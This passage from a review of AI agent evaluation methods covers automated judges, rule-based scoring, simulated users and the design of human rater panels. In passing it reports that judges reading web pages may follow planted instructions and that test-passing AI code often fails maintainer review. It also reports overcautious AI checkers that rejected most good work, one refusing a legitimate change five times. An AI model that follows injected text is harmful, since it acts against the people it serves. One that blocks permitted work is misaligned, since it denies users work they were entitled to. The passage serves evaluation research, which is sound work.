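The last column weights the 120 episodes to represent all 2,160. Passing every episode would score 57%, and GPT-4.1-mini barely beat that. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger reasoning model, did clearly better. When it was given the policy document, it caught every forbidden change but also rejected most of the good work. A test with only bad episodes would have missed those wrong rejections.

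The write check's perfect score on forbidden changes is less impressive than it looks. Im counted a change as forbidden only if the task had not called for one, which is what the check detects, and the benchmark supplied the information about what each task called for. A fairer test uses all 53 episodes in which the human reviewers thought the agent had wrongly made, altered or withheld a change. The write check caught 24 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the benchmark's scoring caught 40. Most of the errors the write check missed were changes that the task called for but that had the wrong content or came at the wrong time.

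The benchmark's scoring therefore did best, but a live service can seldom use it because nobody has written down the correct final state for each new customer. Many companies use an automated judge instead. A write check takes little effort to add if they can specify which types of request should lead to a change.

The human reviewers also had trouble judging whether the agent had complied with policy, and initially agreed on only 65% of episodes. Agreement rose to 74%, with a kappa of 0.31, after they decided to count an episode as compliant if its final state complied. Under that definition, the refund without an eligibility check would probably pass. Both reviewers worked for the same organisation, and the study doesn't show whether experienced airline staff would agree more often.

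None of the evaluators matched the reviewers' judgments of policy compliance any better than a rule that calls every episode compliant. Checking the final state also misses some breaches. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues on the airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of agents' database changes broke policy even when the final state was correct.

### When rules miss a success

Rules can also be too strict. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 trajectories of agents using websites to shop, post on forums or manage IT schedules. Six researchers who specialise in web agents reviewed the screenshots and actions and labelled whether each agent had succeeded. On a subset that two of them labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time.

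The researchers then compared these labels with the benchmarks' own rules and 12 automated judges. They measured precision (the share of reported successes that were real) and recall, or sensitivity (the share of real successes that the evaluator reported).

The successes that the rules reported were usually real (83.8% precision), but the rules missed nearly half of all real successes (55.9% recall). One reason is that a rule may accept only one particular listing for a second-hand phone and fail an agent that finds another, equally good one. The most precise AI judge, GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

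Dividing recall by precision gives the number of successes reported for every real one. This ratio is 0.67 for the rules, which understated the agents' success rate by about a third, and 1.19 for GPT-4o, which overstated it by about a fifth. Two developers testing the same agent could therefore publish very different results, even if both calculated correctly, because one used the rules and the other used GPT-4o.

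The judges in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well be more precise. Side effects were especially hard for the tested judges to detect. Lù and colleagues tried four ways of showing the final web page to GPT-4o mini, and at best 7.2% of its warnings about side effects were correct, so someone would have to check about 14 warnings to find one real problem.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

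A judge that only reads a log depends on what the log contains. If an agent reports that it has fixed a program, the judge may need to run the program to check. In the refund example, the judge could query the payment system to see whether the money went out once, twice or not at all.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that use checks like these to reach a verdict. Most commonly, the systems run code or search for information. Others open files, zoom in on part of an image, click through an app or pass a step of a proof to a mathematical solver. Some follow a fixed list of checks, while others choose each check based on the last result.

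Such tools can show the judge what the log leaves out, such as the contents of a file, and supply facts that the judge model lacks, such as the current dose of a drug. In the January version of the survey, You and colleagues described judges with these tools as more robust and easier to verify. They are more cautious in the November version because they added a comparison on three public tests of judges, mostly with small models, and found no consistent advantage.

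On one of the tests, RM-Bench, the best of five judges with extra checks scored 83.7%, compared with 73.9% for the best judge that only reasoned about the text. On another, JudgeBench, the best judge with extra checks scored 66.7%, slightly below the best text-only judge at 67.7%. The other four judges with extra checks scored between 45% and 52% on JudgeBench.

These tests use fixed pairs of answers, though, with no customer database to query or agent's work to open, so they can't measure how much a judge gains from inspecting what an agent did. More direct evidence comes from a study by Zhuge and colleagues, cited by Mohammadi, in which a judge that inspected an agent's intermediate work outperformed an ordinary judge.

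Each extra check also takes time and money, and a bad search result early on can introduce errors into every later step. A web page or file may contain instructions that the judge wrongly follows, and a judge with access to a live system might change something by accident. Giving the judge read-only access would prevent most of these accidental changes.

### High agreement on narrow criteria

Automated judges do much better when someone has decided exactly what they should check. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents on 130 requests that left out some details, such as a request to book the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. For that request, the judge checked separate criteria, including whether the agent made a reservation and whether it chose the right restaurant, time and number of people. Across 100 trajectories, the judge agreed with human annotators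 on 95.7% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.89.

Gritta and colleagues had similar success with yes-or-no questions about procedure, such as whether the agent used a search tool to find the race calendar. GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, matched human answers on 94% to 99% of questions. Agreement was at least 94% even for an agent built on o3-mini that completed only about half of the required steps, so the judge could not have scored that well by nearly always answering yes. The study was small, with 133 questions on 20 tasks.

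In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) write their criteria as short notes, such as that the agent should enable Wi-Fi. A judge checks each note against the log several times, and the majority verdict counts. The judge needs no access to the system itself, so the method works for many kinds of agent, but the judge can't discover anything the log doesn't record.

The judges in Im's study did much worse because, even when they had the airline's whole policy, they had to work out which clauses applied and what the agent should have done. Ning and colleagues gave their judge the correct choices for each task, so it only had to check whether the agent had made them. People had already done the harder part, which was working out those choices. Each task had about five criteria, and experts reviewed every task twice before it was used.

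High agreement on narrow criteria is still valuable because it means a judge can search a long record for a specific event about as well as a person can. But the list of criteria, like any rubric, may be incomplete. An agent might meet every criterion for the restaurant booking and also send an embarrassing message to the user's employer.

### Grading finished work

Some work is hard to judge with a checklist. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design, which had originally taken human freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. They also judged automated evaluation inadequate, because a grader has to open many kinds of file, watch videos, rotate 3D models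 and play games.

The evaluators were trained workers and subject experts. Before starting, they watched instructional videos and read about common faults in AI work, such as a house that changes shape between two views. They compared each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. If the freelancer's work had a small flaw, they had to forgive a similar flaw in the AI's. Three evaluators assessed each project, and the majority decided.

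As of October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of projects. We can infer little about current agents from that figure, but the grading method is still instructive. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each failed 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore almost no evidence of whether evaluators can recognise the rare success.

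Two other checks are more convincing. Mazeika and colleagues re-examined every deliverable that the evaluators had accepted. Two of the researchers also graded a random sample of 50 projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. When evaluators instead compared two AI deliverables and could call them equal, they agreed with each other 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. They chose opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases.

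In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from each task's occupation compared a model's work with another professional's, without knowing which was which. The researchers also built an automated grader, which agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time. The gap is small partly because the professionals often disagreed among themselves. OpenAI released the automated grader as an experiment and did not replace its human graders with it.

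Software allows an unusually direct comparison of rules with specialists, because programmers write automated tests for their code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, to review AI-written changes that had passed such tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these changes, after adjusting for how often they also rejected human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

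Some of the AI-written changes broke other code or failed to do the job, and others were too poorly written to maintain. The tests caught none of these problems. The comparison slightly disadvantages the agents because they could not revise their work after a review, which human programmers normally do. The agents were from 2024 and 2025, so maintainers may reject a different share of changes today.

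### Time limits and long trajectories

Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes comparing an AI deliverable with a human one, and at most 30 minutes comparing two AI deliverables. The comparisons took 11.4 and 17.4 minutes on average. These limits were reasonable for work with glaring faults, since evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. More than a third of the deliverables were incomplete, and about one in six included corrupted, empty or unusable files.

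Approving good work takes longer than rejecting bad work, because the evaluator has to check all of it for flaws. As agents improve, people who run out of time may pass work that should fail. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Re-examining every success, as they do, will also take a lot of effort once successes are common.

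Trajectories can be too long for a reviewer to read in full. Gritta and colleagues' GPT-4.1 agent accumulated more than 400,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, while answering the question about Formula 1. That is roughly 300,000 words, or 20 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. A reviewer has to skim, search for particular steps or rely on a shortened version. Bousetouane also cites older research on automation, in which people who passively monitored a system became less aware of what was happening and intervened less effectively.

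Shortened messages can leave out a fact the reviewer needs. In some of Im's episodes, a second model checked each change before the agent could make it. To save space, the software showed this model only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case, an order's status appeared at character 950, and the model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status. Im found a similar fault in the software that prepared material for the human reviewers and fixed it before they started.

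None of these studies varied the time limit or trajectory length to measure the effect on human accuracy, so they don't establish how long a reviewer needs. A sensible precaution is to let reviewers open the full record whenever a summary leaves them unsure. Lù and colleagues went further and gave their annotators access to the websites in case the screenshots were not enough.

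## Can simulated users replace real ones?

The customers in Im's airline and shop episodes were simulated users, language models that play the person talking to the agent. A developer can't test a booking agent with a fixed list of messages, because what a customer says next depends on what the agent just said or did. People can play the customer, but hiring them to talk to every new version of an agent is slow and expensive.

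A simulated user writes the customer's side of a conversation with the agent, working from a description of the customer's situation and wishes. It can also rate the agent afterwards, much as a customer would in a satisfaction survey. An unrealistic rating affects only the score, but an unrealistic message can also change what the agent does.

### People in the simulator's place

The benchmark Im used had a predecessor, tau-bench, which has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks and also scores the agent mainly by the final state of the database.

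In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University kept the tasks and scoring but replaced the simulator with people. They recruited 451 American adults online to play the customers described in the instructions, chat with an agent built on GPT-5.2 and then answer a survey about it. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

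The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. A developer who relied on a simulator with the highest rate would expect the agent to fail about 22 customers in 100, but it failed about 36 people in 100.

### An index of similarity

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues built the User-Sim Index, the plain average of six scores from 0 to 100:

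1. **Communication style** covers features such as the length, variety and politeness of the user's messages.
2. **Information** covers how much detail the user gives and how early.
3. **Clarification** covers questions, pushback, and expressions of doubt or certainty.
4. **Reaction to errors** covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan.
5. **Outcomes** compares the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people.
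6. **Ratings** compares the simulator's survey answers with people's.

The first four scores come from counting words and patterns in the user's messages. For each feature, the researchers calculate:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (simulator's value + people's value)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite word such as "please", compared with 15.3% of people's. The similarity is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48.

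To score outcomes, the researchers sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty and find the gap between the two success rates in each band. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. This average is called the expected calibration error, and an error of 12 percentage points gives a score of 88. The ratings score also falls as the average difference between the simulator's answers and people's answers grows.

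The table shows the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first column compares the groups of people with one another.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
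| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the second-lowest index of the 27 general-purpose models, but when it simulated the user, the agent's success rates were as close to those with real users as the rates for two groups of real users were to each other. This may be partly luck, since at least one of 31 simulators was likely to come close by chance. Still, for a developer who only wants to estimate a success rate, the outcomes score is more useful than the full index, of which it makes up a sixth.

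The 97.4 for people's ratings looks too high. It would mean that two strangers who had separate conversations differed by one step on a five-point scale in only about one in ten answers. Perhaps the researchers compared group averages instead. Even if people had scored only 74 on ratings, as the simulators typically did, their index would still be about 89.

More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. The index tended to rise with general ability only among OpenAI's GPT models. Developers therefore can't assume that the next generation of models will close the gap between simulated and real users without deliberate work.

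### Customers who are too helpful

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer gave a name and postcode only when the agent asked, and couldn't say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the order number, asked for the refund through PayPal and finished in three turns.

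In another, the agent pulled up a reservation that didn't match the trip. The person replied "Wrong reservation", twice. GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right booking, but also told the agent to add three bags to the one already pulled up.

People wrote 29.0% of their messages in three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o as a simulated user. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did (14.6% of messages against 7.3%) and was more than twice as likely to suggest a different approach (19.1% against 8.4%). Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent, which rarely has to deal with an impatient customer or draw out missing details.

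That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't show which habits raised the success rate. Some of the measured differences lower the similarity score but probably don't affect the success rate at all. On a set of 50 tasks, for example, GPT-5-mini used a dash in 59% of its messages, while people used one in 1.7% of theirs. The measure of reactions to errors is also rough, because it counts words like "instead" whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

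### Ratings from simulated users

Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1's ratings in the most detail. These matched people's ratings about as well as the average simulator's did. GPT-5.1 was lenient about the experience, as automated judges often are. Its ratings of whether the agent felt human-like ("no", "partially" or "yes") were on average 1.11 steps higher than people's, more than half the length of the scale. It also gave much higher ratings than people did for willingness to use the agent again, but it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

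People also disagreed with the benchmark's rule-based scoring. They judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. The researchers conclude that the scoring is almost unrelated to quality as users perceive it.

The benchmark may still have been right about some of that 70.6% of failures. The participants had the customer's instructions but not the correct final state of the database, so they could be satisfied when the agent had exchanged the wrong item or broken the shop's policy. In other cases the rules may have rejected a good solution, and other researchers have found faults in tau-bench's tasks and scoring. The study doesn't separate these causes. Developers need both kinds of evidence, because good service includes both a satisfied customer and a correct record.

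### Which users simulators represent worst

All the participants in the Carnegie Mellon study lived in the United States, and most spoke English as their first language. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

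The researchers ran each of tau-bench's shop tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five, so the simulated success rate averaged 50% by design. Each participant then tried four of the tasks with the same agent. The last column of the table gives the average gap between the simulated and human success rates across the six levels of difficulty.

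| Group | Agent's success rate | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
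| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulator represented AAVE speakers worst, especially those aged 35 to 54. Among adults under 35, it was equally far off for AAVE speakers and Indians. For young speakers of Standard American English, the agent's overall success rate was almost the same as the simulated 50%, but the average gap across tasks was still 13 points. The simulator underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others, and these errors cancelled out in the overall rate.

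Some of this gap would exist even if the simulator were perfect. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five trial runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Tasks chosen because the agent failed every run will therefore tend to look easier when retried, and tasks it completed every time will tend to look harder. This affects all the groups, so it can't easily explain why the gap was larger for AAVE speakers. Part of that difference reflects the agent's lower success rate with them, since every group was compared with the same simulated rate.

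The difference in success between the two American groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. They can't say whether dialect caused it, because dialect and race were correlated in the sample. The sample included only 22 AAVE speakers aged 55 and over, compared with about 40 people in each of the other groups. Differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

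Changing the simulator also changed the results. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet simulated the customer and 75.9% of the time when Claude 4.5 Sonnet did. The newer model may have simulated the customer better, or its training data may have included the benchmark.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that compared models working alone, people using the same models, and simulated people using them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common health problems and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

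The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each person read up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
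|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better at choosing the level of care than people who didn't, and the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the group without a model.

Most of the right answers were lost at two points. First, the models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, often because people had left out necessary information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Second, people often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0%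 were correct. Of the conditions people finally listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two people used very similar words to describe the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

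The simulated patients were poor guides to which scenarios people would find difficult. On scenarios where they scored ten points higher, people scored only two to three points higher for choosing the level of care, and no higher for naming conditions. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios for each model. The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one, so running another hundred would probably have added very little.

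Bean and colleagues collected their data in the autumn of 2024, and current models are much stronger. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models and members of the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines a newer product, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, but it uses 60 written cases rather than real users. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, although it recognised classic ones such as stroke. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change if the case mentioned friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. Real patients may well repeat such remarks, but a test on written cases can't show how often they do or whether they follow the advice.

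A newer model could narrow the gap by asking better questions and recommending one clear course of action instead of listing possibilities. It could also widen the gap if its medical knowledge improved faster than its conversational skill.

### Paid role-players are not customers

The participants in all three of these human studies were playing assigned roles. In one tau-bench task, the customer has just won the lottery and wants the most expensive version of everything. In another, the customer wants to exchange a skateboard and a garden hose. If the participant forgets the hose, the task fails, but a real customer who wanted a different hose would probably remember it or come back the next day.

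Whether simulators make things too easy depends partly on why real people make errors. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone in 28 of the human conversations and 18 of the simulated ones. Some of the human errors are misunderstandings that a deployed agent will have to handle. Others may arise only because participants were following somebody else's instructions for a small payment, and the researchers don't report how many. If there were many, an agent might do better with real customers than the human results suggest.

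People playing a role could also be easier to serve than real customers because they lose nothing if the agent cancels the wrong flight, and they have agreed to keep going until the task is done. The Carnegie Mellon team also used GPT-5 to check whether each person had played the role well enough, and kept only the conversations that passed. In a trial on 51 conversations, this filter rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If it tended to reject curt or careless people, those who remained would have been unusually cooperative.

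Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they acknowledge that their participants felt none of the urgency of being ill. A frightened patient might describe symptoms less clearly, but she can tell the chatbot how the pain feels, while a participant knows only what the scenario says. Ecological validity is therefore also a problem for studies with human participants. These participants are still closer to real users than a model is, because people misread messages and get bored, and a model seldom imitates either.

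### Better prompts and trained simulators

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a GPT-5-mini simulator behave more like a person by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

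The fall in the index slightly exaggerates the failure because the similarity formula depends on ratios, so small changes in rare behaviour have large effects. Emotional messages fell from 1.3% to 0.7% of the total, and that alone lowered the score for that feature by 30 points. The gap in success rates is larger and harder to dismiss.

Seshadri and colleagues asked their simulator only to be less polite. This narrowed the gap by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers, 6.2 for Indians and 4.2 for Kenyans, but widened it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English and 1.0 for Nigerians. Giving the simulator a local name and city narrowed the gap for Indians by 7.9 points and widened it for Kenyans by 8.6. A prompt that improves the match with one group can evidently worsen it for another, so a developer needs conversations with real members of each group to check its effect.

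Four of the 31 simulators in the Carnegie Mellon study were models that developers had specially trained to imitate users or sound human. The best scored only 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with all four than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' trouble following the role rather than to realism. Some of the four opened conversations by introducing themselves as the customer service agent. At least three were small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence against training as a method. A larger model trained on many real customer conversations might do much better.

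### Simulate broadly, then check with people

Developers often want to know which of two agents is better, and a simulator that inflates both agents' scores equally could still rank them correctly. Neither tau-bench study can show whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each tested only one agent with people.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a way to check simulator results without repeating every test with people. Developers would compare agents broadly using simulators, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks covering every domain. They would report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stayed the same. A developer choosing among six booking agents might run all of them on every task with several simulators, then have people from the groups it serves try the best two or three on a few dozen tasks. If the developer also uses human conversations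 to improve the simulator, Zhou and colleagues advise testing the simulator on a separate set of conversations.

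## How should a panel of human raters be chosen and run?

Anyone who uses human raters to check an AI system has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to keep their answers honest. Suppose a team in New South Wales, Australia, is deciding whether to release an agent it has built to answer tenants' legal questions. The agent searches tenancy law and official guidance, asks for missing facts, and either answers or refers the tenant to an advice service.

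### Starting from the claim

The claim that the agent is trustworthy is too broad to test, so it is more useful to test narrower claims. Lawyers can judge whether the agent states the law correctly, cites sources that support what it says and recognises when it should not answer, but only tenants can show whether they understand its answers and could act on them.

A panel that judges only accuracy can miss serious faults. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested five versions of a system on 300 questions about New South Wales tenancies. They defined seven "hard failures", any one of which fails a response however good the rest is. These include using law from the wrong jurisdiction, citing a source that doesn't exist, stating an unsupported deadline and sounding certain about an unclear point. Between the simplest version and the one with the most safeguards,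 accuracy rose only from 82.3% to 84.0%, but the number of responses with a hard failure fell from 62 to 17. No tenants took part, so the study can't show whether the safer responses were also more useful to them.

### Whose judgment each question needs

In the OpenEvidence study, Feng and colleagues matched physicians to questions using the specialties listed in a national registry. Legal questions also need specialists. In *JudgmentBench*, a study of how lawyers rate AI-written legal work, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let lawyers skip tasks outside their expertise. This is simpler than matching raters to questions, but it works only if raters know their own limits.

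Specialists aren't the best judges of everything. Feng and colleagues suspect that matching physicians to questions improved the physicians' ratings of accuracy but may have worsened their ratings of clinical utility. Similarly, a caseworker who deals with every kind of housing problem may know better than a specialist barrister whether a tenant can get an appointment before a hearing.

Tenants shouldn't have to judge whether an answer gets the law right. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (2025) reports accuracy scores from 100 users, but unless those users knew the law, the scores measure how convincing the answers were. Asking lay raters which answer they prefer doesn't test accuracy either. In *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), lay people favoured a language model's legal advice over a lawyer's, even though they could tell the two apart.

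The tenancy team might therefore divide the work like this:

| Raters | What they see | What they answer | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy lawyers | The conversation, the cited sources and the agent's steps | Is the law right for this tenancy? Do the sources support it? Should the agent have answered? Is there a hard failure? | Rubric with a reason for each failure |
| Advice-service caseworkers | The conversation | Is the suggested next step realistic? Is any referral to the right place? | Yes or no, with a comment |
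| Tenants | The agent in its real interface | What would you do next, and by when? What might stop you? What was unclear? | Open questions, then short scales |

Asking tenants what they would do next tests their understanding better than asking whether the AI's answer was clear, because a lawyer can check what they say. In the British trial of medical chatbots, people often failed to pick out the right suggestion when the chatbot's reply contained it.

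### Recruitment, credentials and pay

Inviting a balanced mix of raters doesn't guarantee a balanced panel. Feng and colleagues had invitations sent to physicians in proportion to the specialties of the questions, and to both users and non-users of OpenEvidence, but only 1.2% of those invited finished. Recruiting both users and non-users still let them check whether familiarity with the product affected the ratings.

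The tenancy team should make the same check for lawyers who mostly represent tenants and those who mostly represent landlords, since they may differ on how boldly a tenant should act. It should also look up each lawyer's practising certificate and ask about recent tenancy cases, because a lawyer can hold a certificate without knowing tenancy law.

The cost of expert time depends heavily on where the experts come from. Of the 51 lawyers in the study by Yang and colleagues, 11 worked at large law firms and took part through the firms' pro bono programmes. The other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a company that supplies data for AI development. The researchers valued the firm lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour and the others' at $125, for a total of about $48,500 over 242 hours. At those rates, the firm lawyers must have contributed only about 21 hours. Paying by the hour is safer than paying per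 answer, which rewards rushing.

Whoever recruits and pays the raters may have an interest in the result, as OpenEvidence did. The tenancy team could avoid this by having a university recruit the raters and keep the record of which system wrote each answer. Raters should also declare any work for the developer or its competitors.

The tenants on the panel should include people from the groups the agent will serve, such as those in shared houses, those in social housing and those who speak little English. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) summarises US government guidance that evaluations should represent the relevant population and protect participants. Tenants with a real dispute will probably ask the most realistic questions, but they might also act on a wrong answer, so a lawyer should go through the agent's advice with them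 before they leave.

### Training with practice items

Lawyers can mark the same work very differently. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal writing, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts. The markers had a model solution but no points scheme, and the highest and lowest marks for a script were on average 6.47 points apart on an 18-point scale. In another German study, the spread was 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one.

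Practice items can expose such differences before they affect the results. Each lawyer on the tenancy panel might mark the same ten answers alone, then compare verdicts with the others. If two of them disagree about whether leaving out a deadline is a hard failure, the instructions need to define "hard failure" more clearly. The team should plant faults in the practice answers, such as a correct rule from the wrong state, and shouldn't reuse those answers in the evaluation. High-stakes exams also mix in scripts with known marks to show whether a marker has become stricter or more lenient.

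Tenants should practise only with the rating form. Teaching them tenancy law would make them less like the people who will use the agent.

### Careless and AI-assisted answers

Some raters will rush or stop reading. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, then removed 19 of them for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They checked how often each person took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median time of two minutes per conversation. Feng and colleagues used a looser rule and dropped only ratings made in under 10 seconds, so a physician who spent 20 seconds on two long answers would have passed.

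Removing raters can also change the makeup of a panel. In *DICES Dataset*, the panel lost 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, so it went from evenly split to 55% women. A team should compare its panel before and after exclusions, especially if it recruited people to represent particular groups.

Attention checks catch people who aren't reading. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, put three checks in each batch of 30 posts. Each check told the rater which label to choose, and the researchers discarded the batch if the rater failed two of the three. A language model would probably pass such checks easily.

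Raters who hand the work to a chatbot are harder to catch. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using AI. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and very fast completion, neither of which proves that someone used AI. Detection software is also unreliable, particularly for text that a person and a model wrote together. Raters who mostly tick boxes leave even less evidence, because they produce little writing to examine.

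Preventing raters from using AI is therefore more useful than detecting it. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* prohibited AI use, blocked known AI browsing agents and flagged people who selected and copied text. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest considering supervised sessions when human judgment is essential. They also advise researchers to publish their exclusion rules and report results with and without the excluded answers.

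The lawyers need to look up legislation and cases, so the tenancy team can't simply lock down their browsers. It could list the databases they may use, prohibit chatbots and run some sessions in person.

### Blinding, order and formatting

Raters shouldn't know which system wrote an answer, because a famous name or loyalty to a colleague's project could sway them. Feng and colleagues hid the names, randomized which answer appeared first and used the same layout for every answer. They worried that raters might still recognize a system by its citation style, so they used the ratings made without citations for their main analysis. The tenancy lawyers have to check the sources, so the team should instead convert all citations to one style.

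Layout can affect ratings of content too. *SurveyLens* (2026) suggests that experts who compared long AI-written literature reviews were partly judging content by headings and section titles.

Even with a uniform layout, raters can see which answer is longer. In the OpenEvidence study, GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was longer. The tenancy team should therefore check how far length explains the lawyers' ratings. It could also check whether the blinding worked by asking the lawyers at the end to guess which system wrote each answer.

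Tenants should see the agent as it will appear when released, because a cluttered screen or a long block of text may affect whether they can use the advice. If tenants try two versions, the team should randomize the order.

### Workload and independent judgment

Long sessions tire raters. Everyone on the DICES panel judged all 350 conversations, which would take nearly 12 hours at the median speed. Feng and colleagues assigned each physician at most 18 questions, and Yang and colleagues encouraged lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on an evaluation. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends short sessions, separate passes for different qualities, and checks for changes in a rater's standards. A tenancy lawyer who opens every cited source might judge only a few answers in an hour.

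Raters should record their verdicts before they discuss them. Nagl cites evidence that markers move towards a grade they have already seen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 people, in which raters who saw a model's suggested labels tended to adopt them. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster. If the tenancy team also uses an automated judge, the lawyers shouldn't see its verdict until they have given theirs.

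### Are rubrics less accurate than direct comparisons?

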